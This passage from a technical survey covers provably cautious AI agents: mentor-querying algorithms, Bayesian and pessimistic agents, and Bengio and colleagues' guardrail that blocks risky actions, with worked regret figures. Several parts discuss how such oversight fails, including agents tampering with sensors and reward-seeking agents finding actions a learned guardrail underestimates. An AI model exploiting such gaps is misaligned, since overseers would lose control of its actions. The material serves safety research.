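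The number of extra questions depends on $n$, the number of dimensions that describe a situation. Covering a region at a spacing of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^n$ answers. Plaut and colleagues choose

$$k = T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}, \qquad \varepsilon = T^{-\frac{1}{n+1}}.$$

Without constants and logarithms, the agent makes $T/k = T^{1/(2n+2)}$ mistakes, each costing $\varepsilon$. Its safety regret, the sum over all steps of its extra risk compared with the mentor, is therefore $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. The number of questions is of the same order as $k$. For a million steps, this gives:

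| Dimensions | Familiar distance $\varepsilon$ | Mistakes | Safety regret | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 32 | 0.03 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 1.9 | 0.53 | 534,000 |

In ten dimensions, the agent asks the mentor at more than half of all steps, yet its chance of survival may still be 53 percentage points below the mentor's. Reducing the safety regret tenfold requires a run 10,000 times as long in one dimension and $10^{22}$ times as long in ten.

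The missing factors are also large. When situations are smooth, the bound includes a factor of $d\log T + 1/\sigma$, where $d$ is the VC dimension. This factor is about 15 for a single lane change with uniformly random positions, which raises the one-dimensional figure from 0.03 to 0.47.

The choice of $\varepsilon$ could be improved in one dimension. Lowering it from 0.001 to 0.00003 would reduce the safety regret given by the general theorem from 0.03 to about 0.001, and the robot would ask roughly twice as many questions. In ten dimensions, the same adjustment would reduce the regret only from 0.53 to 0.50. The rates in the 2024 paper balance regret against questions differently, giving a regret of 0.01 with 100,000 questions in one dimension.

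These are worst-case guarantees, and an easy problem may need far fewer questions. With one change of lane and random positions, the robot could ask only at positions where the remaining candidate policies disagree, as SABRE's robot does with gaps in the corridor. It would then need about 28 questions in a million steps and never make a mistake. This rule doesn't help with the mentor who brakes in one short stretch, because that stretch could lie between any two positions the robot has already asked about, so it would have to ask at almost every step.

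The agent also needs to know $T$ from the start. If the mentor is optimal, the agent's total risk never shrinks during a run, so the bound goes to zero only because an agent that plans a longer run uses a smaller $\varepsilon$ from the first step. Plaut and colleagues state that a standard technique, restarting the algorithm with a horizon twice as long each time, removes the need to know $T$. However, using a smaller $\varepsilon$ in later runs doesn't remove the risk from earlier ones. In one dimension, if the first run has a million steps, the bounds for that run and all later runs add up to about 0.2 rather than zero.

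### From survival to reward

So far, the agent and the mentor have faced the same situations. In an MDP, the agent's actions determine which states it reaches, and it has to earn reward as well as survive. The third reduction shows that the same algorithm also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

Reward regret compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state but runs separately. Plaut and colleagues divide it into two parts. The action-based part is what the agent loses by acting differently from the mentor in the states the agent reaches. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so this part is at most the number of mistakes, which is about 32 in the one-dimensional example. The state-based part is what the agent loses by reaching worse states than the mentor would have.

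State-based losses can last for the rest of the run. If a wrong action gives the agent an extra 3% chance of ending up in Hell, the agent loses up to 0.03 units of expected reward at every later step. If $L = 1$, these losses total at most $T$ times the safety regret. Over a million steps, that is about 32,000 units, or 3% of the largest possible reward.

This is why the total safety regret must vanish, while the reward regret need only vanish on average. Suppose a robot has an extra 0.0001 risk of being lost at every step. Its safety regret over a million steps is 100, which looks negligible when averaged per step. But the robot is almost certain to be lost, typically within the first 10,000 steps, and it then earns nothing for the rest of the run. Missing out on 100 units of ordinary reward over the same million steps would make almost no difference.

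The agent never sees its payoffs, so its behaviour doesn't depend on them, and the safety bound holds for every choice of payoffs that satisfies local generalization. The proof uses this by choosing a set of next states for each step and treating the probability of landing in that set as the payoff. The safety bound then limits how far the agent's distribution over states can drift from the mentor's. This requires the dynamics to satisfy local generalization too, meaning that copying the mentor's action from a similar state must lead to nearly the same distribution of next states.

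Ignoring logarithms and constants, the reward regret and the number of questions both grow like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Both therefore grow more slowly than $T$, and the 2024 paper had left open whether this was possible in an MDP with irreversible actions and a single episode. Earlier regret guarantees for agents with a mentor assumed a finite number of states, so an agent could eventually ask about every one. Here there may be infinitely many, and the agent may never see the same state twice.

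### A mentor who answers in time

At one step per second, a million steps take less than 12 days. On average, a mentor would have to answer a question every 32 seconds in one dimension and about every two seconds in ten dimensions.

The agent needs the mentor's answer before acting only in unfamiliar situations. At the random steps in familiar situations, it acts on its own prediction and uses the answer only to train its learner, so the answer can come later. In one dimension, on the order of 1,000 of the 32,000 questions come from unfamiliar situations. The theorem does not cover cases where the mentor is asleep during one of these questions, or where a car needs an answer within a tenth of a second.

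The theorem also assumes that the mentor follows a fixed policy. If the mentor errs once in an unfamiliar situation, the agent records the wrong action as correct and may repeat it in similar situations whenever the learner predicts it.

Liaw and Plaut designed their abstaining agent to work without a mentor, because providing a human supervisor for every AI system may be impractical. The agent commits only within a distance of about $\ln T$ from its familiar input. It divides this region into small cells and stops committing in a cell once the evidence shows that the reward there is negative. This caution is needed because an agent that always commits on the first input can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough.

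With $n$-dimensional inputs, the main term of their regret bound grows like $T^{(n+1)/(n+2)}(\ln T)^{n+1}$. For a million steps in one dimension, the first factor is 10,000 and the second is about 190. Their product is about 1.9 million, while an agent that never commits loses at most one million.

The losses that Liaw and Plaut's agent tolerates grow with $T$. They acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable for every $T$, since a long enough run makes any fixed loss negligible. But a longer run doesn't make a robot's fall down the stairs negligible, and they suggest studying MDPs with inescapable states instead.

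### A meaningful distance between states

The familiarity check works only if similar states call for similar actions. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk rose abruptly at 3 mm, a distance based on size alone would treat two very different cases as nearly the same. A better description of the cases would put them far apart.

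The agent needs to know only the exact distance to the nearest relevant answer, not this description or the constant $L$. Plaut and colleagues compare knowing that distance to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and they describe building such a detector as a major open problem.

An experiment by Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) suggests how this assumption can fail. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* studied agents in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent is supposed to reach a coin. These agents can learn a different goal that matches the real one during training but not afterwards. The researchers let the agents ask a supervisor for help and compared several ways of deciding when to ask.

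Asking for help consistently improved performance, but the methods that relied on the agent's internal state asked only after the agent had made mistakes. Further tests suggested that the internal state didn't represent the coin at all. If an agent used such a state to measure distance, two scenes that differed only in the coin's position would look identical, so moving the coin wouldn't prompt it to ask. Unlike an agent in CoinRun, a robot on the stairs can't recover from asking too late.

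The experiment doesn't test the theorem, because the agents weren't running the algorithm. Trinh and colleagues conclude that a method for asking has to suit the way the agent was trained.

### A known class of policies

The agent must also know a class of policies that contains the mentor's. Suppose the robot considers only policies with a single change of lane, but the mentor keeps left, moves right for a tenth of the gallery, and then returns to the left. If the learner settles on "always left", it predicts wrongly throughout the middle stretch. Except near the edges of that stretch, the mentor has never answered "left" nearby, so the robot asks. It stays nearly as safe as the mentor but asks at about a tenth of all steps for as long as it runs.

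The check gives less protection if the mentor changes lanes very often. With sections 0.0005 long and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001, the robot soon has answers for both lanes within the familiar distance of almost every position. It then follows its learner into the wrong lane about half the time, and the small risks can add up as they do in the impossibility proof.

A larger policy class would help but takes more computation. For smooth situations, the learner replaces the class with a finite list of representative policies and updates a weight for each. Over $T$ steps, the list may need up to $(41T)^d$ policies. For a million steps, that is 41 million if $d = 1$ and about $7\times10^{22}$ if $d = 3$.

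Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because the mentor has to answer so many questions. They suggest starting with recorded examples, so that the mentor's answers don't have to cover the whole space of situations. They also assume that the agent observes the full state, which excludes cases such as a hazard behind a closed door. The agent learns nothing from near misses. A person who survives serious food poisoning becomes more careful about food, but this agent changes its behaviour only when the mentor answers a question.

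## Acting cautiously across several possible models of the world

Unlike the agent that Plaut and colleagues study, a Bayesian agent can learn from everything it observes, including near misses. It starts with a list of possible models of its environment and gives each one a weight, the probability that the model is true. After each observation $o$, it updates the weight of every model $\nu$ by Bayes' rule:

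$$w(\nu \mid o) = \frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(o)}{\sum_{\nu'} w(\nu')\,\nu'(o)},$$

where $\nu(o)$ is the probability of the observation under that model. The starting weights are the prior and the updated ones the posterior. The agent can then refuse any action that would be too dangerous under some sufficiently plausible model. (The error bands from Gaussian processes do something similar for smooth dynamics.)

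### Three models and two thresholds

Suppose the delivery robot has three routes to the desk and three models of the building. The owner accepts at most a 1% chance of a fall per delivery.

| Route | Time | Risk under model A (weight 90%) | Risk under model B (8%) | Risk under model C (2%) | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 1 minute | 0.1% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.70% |
| Main corridor | 2 minutes | 0.1% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.49% |
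| Long way round | 5 minutes | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.10% |

A robot that averaged over the models would take the shortcut, because 0.70% is within the limit. If model C is true, it would fall on 30% of its deliveries. A cautious robot ignores models below some plausibility threshold and applies the limit under each remaining model. With a threshold of 5%, it considers A and B, so it rules out the main corridor but still takes the shortcut. With a threshold of 1%, it also considers C and goes the long way round. If A is true, as is most likely, this wastes four minutes on every delivery.

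The waste can continue indefinitely, because the long route carries the same risk under all three models and using it provides no evidence about which one is true. That evidence has to come from someone else. Suppose the owner sends an old, expendable robot through the shortcut. After two safe trips, the weight of C drops to just under 1%, and the cautious robot starts using the shortcut too. But two safe trips in a row would happen 49% of the time even if C were true.

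### An advisor who is only sometimes right

In Kosoy's method, the agent gets the missing evidence from an advisor who can act on its behalf. The agent has $N$ hypotheses, each describing both the dynamics and the advisor's behaviour. In every state, the advisor must avoid actions that reduce the reward still achievable in the long run, and must take a long-run optimal action with probability greater than $\epsilon$. An earlier version of the method required the advisor's most likely action to always be the best one, but *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* dropped that requirement.

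The agent gives all hypotheses equal weight at the start and works in intervals of $T$ steps:

1. At the start of an interval, it draws a hypothesis at random according to the current weights and adopts the best policy under that hypothesis.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the advisor acts.
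3. It updates the weights after every observation and discards any hypothesis whose weight falls below $\eta$.

The check works because the advisor never enters a trap, so any action the advisor might take is safe. The agent therefore avoids every trap unless it discards the true hypothesis. If all $N$ hypotheses are equally likely to be true, the probability of discarding the true one is at most $\eta(N-1)$, which is 2% when $N = 3$ and $\eta = 1\%$.

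Lowering $\eta$ makes the agent safer but also makes it delegate more often. The agent delegates only when its hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do, so each delegation provides information, on the order of $\eta\epsilon$ on average. Since the agent starts with $\ln N$ of uncertainty, the expected number of delegations is at most of order $\ln N/(\eta\epsilon)$. With $N = 3$, $\eta = 1\%$ and $\epsilon = 10\%$, that is about 1,100.

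Regret compares the agent with the best policy from the starting state, so a trap counts in full. The comparison is demanding because the advisor may be a poor guide to reward. Where every action is safe, an advisor who acts at random can satisfy both conditions. As a share of the largest possible reward, regret is at most

$$C\left(N^6 \ln N\left(\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}+|A|\right)(\bar t+1)(1-\gamma)\right)^{1/4},$$

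where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $C$ is an unspecified constant and $\bar t$ is roughly how many steps' worth of reward a non-fatal mistake can cost. Take three hypotheses, four actions, $\epsilon = 10\%$, $\bar t = 10$ and $C = 1$. The bound then guarantees nothing until the planning horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, exceeds about 120,000 steps, and it takes 1.2 billion steps to bring regret below 10%. With ten hypotheses, it takes 3.5 trillion.

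This is a finite-time guarantee, but only for a horizon chosen in advance. The designer has to set $\eta$ and $T$ to suit $\gamma$, and Kosoy notes that the same settings don't work for every horizon.

### Leaving every first time to the mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, study an agent that is not given a definition of harm. The agent's list of models can be infinite, such as every environment that a program can simulate within given limits on time and memory. A model may depend on the whole history, so the agent may never see the same state twice.

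The agent ranks its models by weight and takes them from the top until their total weight exceeds a fraction $\beta$. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case among these models:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_\beta} V_\nu^\pi.$$

In the delivery example, $\beta = 0.95$ would include models A and B, and $\beta = 0.99$ would include all three.

Such an agent avoids anything new, so it needs a mentor to show it better behaviour. At each step it samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and uses them to calculate how much reward the mentor would collect. It hands control to the mentor if that reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if its worst-case value is zero.

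The safety theorem concerns unprecedented events. Let $E$ be any event that a program can recognise from the history within suitable limits, such as the robot driving into the server room. Then with probability at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)},$$

the agent itself never causes $E$ for the first time, at any step of its life. Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true model $\mu$.

The proof pairs the true model $\mu$ with a second model that is identical until $E$ happens and gives zero reward from then on. Until $E$ happens, the two models make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights, $c_E$, stays constant. While the second model is among those the agent considers, any policy that causes $E$ at the next step has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore prefers another policy or, if every policy has a worst-case value of zero, hands control to the mentor.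 The second model can be excluded only if the weight of $\mu$ falls very low. Chance observations can cause this, but the probability that the weight falls to a fraction $1/c$ of its starting value is at most $1/c$.

The theorem requires extreme pessimism. If $w(\mu)$ and $c_E$ are both one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee needs $\beta = 0.99999999$. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor make every decision for an initial period, which could raise the true model's weight before the agent takes over.

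A sufficiently pessimistic agent leaves unprecedented events to the mentor even when they are harmless, such as the first delivery to a new desk, just as it leaves the first trip into the server room. Once the mentor has caused an event, the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent will avoid it.

The safety guarantee holds from the first step, but the performance guarantee is only asymptotic. The agent's policy eventually becomes at least about as good as the mentor's, and the probability that it asks the mentor for help goes to zero, but neither result includes a convergence rate. The agent can also improve on the mentor. If the mentor chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin and one of them earns twice as much, the agent learns to choose that one more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

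Another way to be cautious is to let an agent pursue reward but penalise it for departing from a Bayesian imitation of the mentor. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proves that this gives little protection in new situations. After a simple unprecedented event, the agent can pursue reward almost without restraint and incur only a small total penalty, because the imitation leaves open the possibility that the mentor would do the same. Simple unprecedented events also keep occurring. The complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

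### Making a good record worth protecting

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, obtain a similar safety result with a simpler agent and also give a rate for its performance. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's models also allow a reward of $-L$. Suppose $L = 100$ and familiar behaviour earns 0.9 per step. A new plan could earn at most 1 per step, so the agent rejects it if the chance of it earning $-100$ at every step instead exceeds about 0.1%.

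The agent maximises expected reward under its posterior and doesn't compute a worst case. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to $-1$. It also hands over control at random, with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$, and these random handovers slowly get longer.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's policy is nearly as good as the best mentor's at all but about $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ steps. This is a finite-time result because the bound is explicit, but the bound is large. With a discount factor of 0.9, $L = 10$, one mentor and a prior weight of one in a thousand for the true model, it exceeds the largest possible loss until about 110 billion steps. Random handovers alone still give the mentor about 19% of steps after the first million, and 0.5% after a trillion.

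The performance theorem compares the agent with the mentors starting from the agent's current situation, so a ruined agent could still do well by this measure. Only the safety theorem addresses ruin, by showing that the optimising policy doesn't cause a sufficiently simple event before a mentor has caused it. This guarantee, unlike Cohen and Hutter's bound, doesn't weaken as the true environment becomes more complex.

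### A guardrail that checks each action

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) adds caution through a guardrail, a separate program that can block an agent's actions. Each model of the world, called a theory, gives a probability of harm for each action. The guardrail must bound this probability under the true theory without knowing which theory is true.

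The first bound assumes that observations are independent and come from a fixed distribution. The guardrail finds the theory with the largest product of weight and harm probability, and uses that theory's estimate of the risk. For the shortcut, the products are 0.0009 for A, 0.00008 for B and 0.006 for C, so the estimate is C's 30%. With probability one, there is some number of observations after which this estimate is never below the true risk. The guarantee is only asymptotic, because the theorem puts no limit on that number and the guardrail cannot detect when it has been reached.

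An agent's observations usually depend on its earlier actions, so Bengio and colleagues prove a second, finite-time bound that doesn't need independence. The guardrail considers every theory whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the highest risk these theories assign to an action is at least its true risk, for every action at every step.

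The second bound is nearly tight in the example of the old robot in the shortcut. Model C has a prior weight of 2%. With a threshold of 1%, the theorem's upper bound on the chance that C drops out of consideration if it is true is just over 50%, and the actual chance of two misleading trips was 49%. For 95% confidence, the threshold has to be below 0.1%. It then takes nine safe trips to open the shortcut, and if C is true, the old robot completes nine in a row only 4% of the time.

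Both bounds concern the risk of one action, not of a whole run. A guardrail that allows a 10% risk at each of 25 steps allows a 93% risk of harm overall.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a bandit problem with ten actions, each described by ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list of ten yes-or-no values determines which features add to an action's average reward. The agent starts with equal weight on all 1,024 possible lists. If a reward exceeds a certain level, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, so pursuing reward is dangerous. Episodes last at most 25 steps, and the results are averages over 10,000 episodes.

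A guardrail given the true list almost eliminated deaths when the permitted risk per action was low enough, but allowed many deaths at a limit of 10%. One that averaged over the posterior also allowed no deaths at low limits and frequent deaths at higher ones. The cautious guardrail's results depended mainly on $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ was near 0, it blocked almost every action, so there were few deaths and little reward, and when $\alpha$ was near 1, it blocked few actions and deaths were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as averaging over the posterior, sometimes with more reward and fewer deaths and sometimes the reverse.

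The experiment therefore doesn't show that the cautious rule is better than averaging. For 95% confidence with 1,024 equally likely lists, the theorem requires $\alpha$ below 0.00005, which makes the guardrail extremely restrictive. At larger values of $\alpha$, the guardrail's risk estimates were at least as high as the true risk more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for the less dangerous actions. When the true risk was 50%, a guardrail with a large $\alpha$ usually underestimated it.

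Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, because some simple theories may fit any amount of data yet predict harm from harmless actions. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a related limit for guardrails that check programs before they run. For any non-trivial set of dangerous programs defined by their behaviour, no algorithm can block all of them without also blocking some harmless ones. This limit does not apply to a robot with a short list of actions and models, because a guardrail can check every case.

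Caution does help when more data can't distinguish between two theories. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the sensors record harm. While the sensors work, both theories make the same predictions, so no observation favours either. A guardrail with a low enough $\alpha$ keeps both theories under consideration. If tampering with the sensors counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper with them.

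### When the true model is missing

Every guarantee in this section assumes that the true model is on the list with a positive prior weight. Suppose the shortcut has a 2% risk, which is not in any of the three models. In 1,000 trips, the old robot falls about 20 times. Model A predicts one fall and model C predicts 300, so these trips favour A over C by a factor of more than $10^{100}$. The cautious robot becomes practically certain that the risk is 0.1% and uses the shortcut, although the true risk is twice the permitted one. No reasonable plausibility threshold would prevent this. An owner who compared the 20 falls with the one that model A predicts would see that the list was wrong, but Bayes' rule only compares the models with each other.

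The weights may also never converge. Bengio and colleagues describe a fair coin and an agent that considers only two models of it, biased equally in opposite directions. If the models give heads a probability of 60% and 40%, after 10,000 tosses the agent typically favours one model by odds of around $10^{17}$ to 1. Later tosses will reverse these odds, and the agent will keep switching between near-certainty in one model and near-certainty in the other forever.

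Cohen and Hutter answer that the set of all computable environments is large enough to make the assumption harmless. But a larger set leaves less prior weight for the true model. Under a common prior that halves the weight for each extra bit of description, a true model that takes 100 bits to describe has a weight of about $10^{-30}$. At 95% confidence, the guardrail would have to include models with weights as low as about $4 \times 10^{-32}$, and many of those would predict harm from almost any action.

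Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that no list of models short enough to compute with can include a true model of the real world, because the world includes the agent itself and other systems at least as complex. They implement an alternative in which a hypothesis can be an unweighted set of models, and the agent plans for the worst model in the set. For example, the robot could assume only that the shortcut's risk is between 0 and 5%. This range includes the true risk of 2%, and the robot would avoid the shortcut because 5% is above the limit.

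In simulations, the agent had lower worst-case regret than ordinary reinforcement learning agents under this kind of uncertainty. The implementation handles only problems without states, so it doesn't yet cover actions that cause delayed harm. The truth must still lie inside one of the sets, and larger sets make the agent more cautious.

### Computing the posterior

Updating 1,024 weights takes almost no time, but each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of models. With 50 features, there are about $10^{15}$ models, and a computer that updates a billion weights per second would need 13 days for each observation. Kosoy's finite list of hypotheses avoids this problem only if it is short. Doubling the number of hypotheses also multiplies the horizon needed for a given regret by more than 64.

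Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their agent is tractable only with very simple classes of models. It has to update the weights and then search all policies for the one with the best worst case. Bengio and colleagues say that finding the set of theories for their second bound is also much harder than approximating the posterior.

They suggest training a neural network to estimate the required probabilities. But the theorems don't account for the network's errors, and an agent that searches for high reward may find the actions whose risk the network underestimates. If the network wrongly approves one harmful action in a thousand, and an agent considers 10,000 harmful actions, ten will pass on average. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio set the goal that more computing power should give greater assurance of safety. More computing power can reduce approximation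 errors, but it can't supply a model that is missing from the list.

Later work develops this proposal into a guardrail for other AI systems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a question whose premise has almost no probability can make the answer undefined, and suggests that the guardrail reject such questions. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, ask whether training could produce a predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way. They prove that, at every training step,

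$$\Pr(\text{the predictor is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}}\, R_{\text{shell}}.$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training error, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share. If the share is one in a billion and training can raise it at most a thousandfold, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

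These two figures are invented. The paper argues that both quantities should be small, mainly because training never rewards a prediction for its consequences, but doesn't measure either. The theorem applies at every stage of training, while the claims about accuracy hold only in the limit of unlimited data and computing power. The theorem also defines "dangerous" by the harm expected under the exact Bayesian posterior, so it doesn't cover hazards that the data don't reveal. LawZero, the organisation developing the system, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says it doesn't cover deliberate misuse or isolated honest mistakes.
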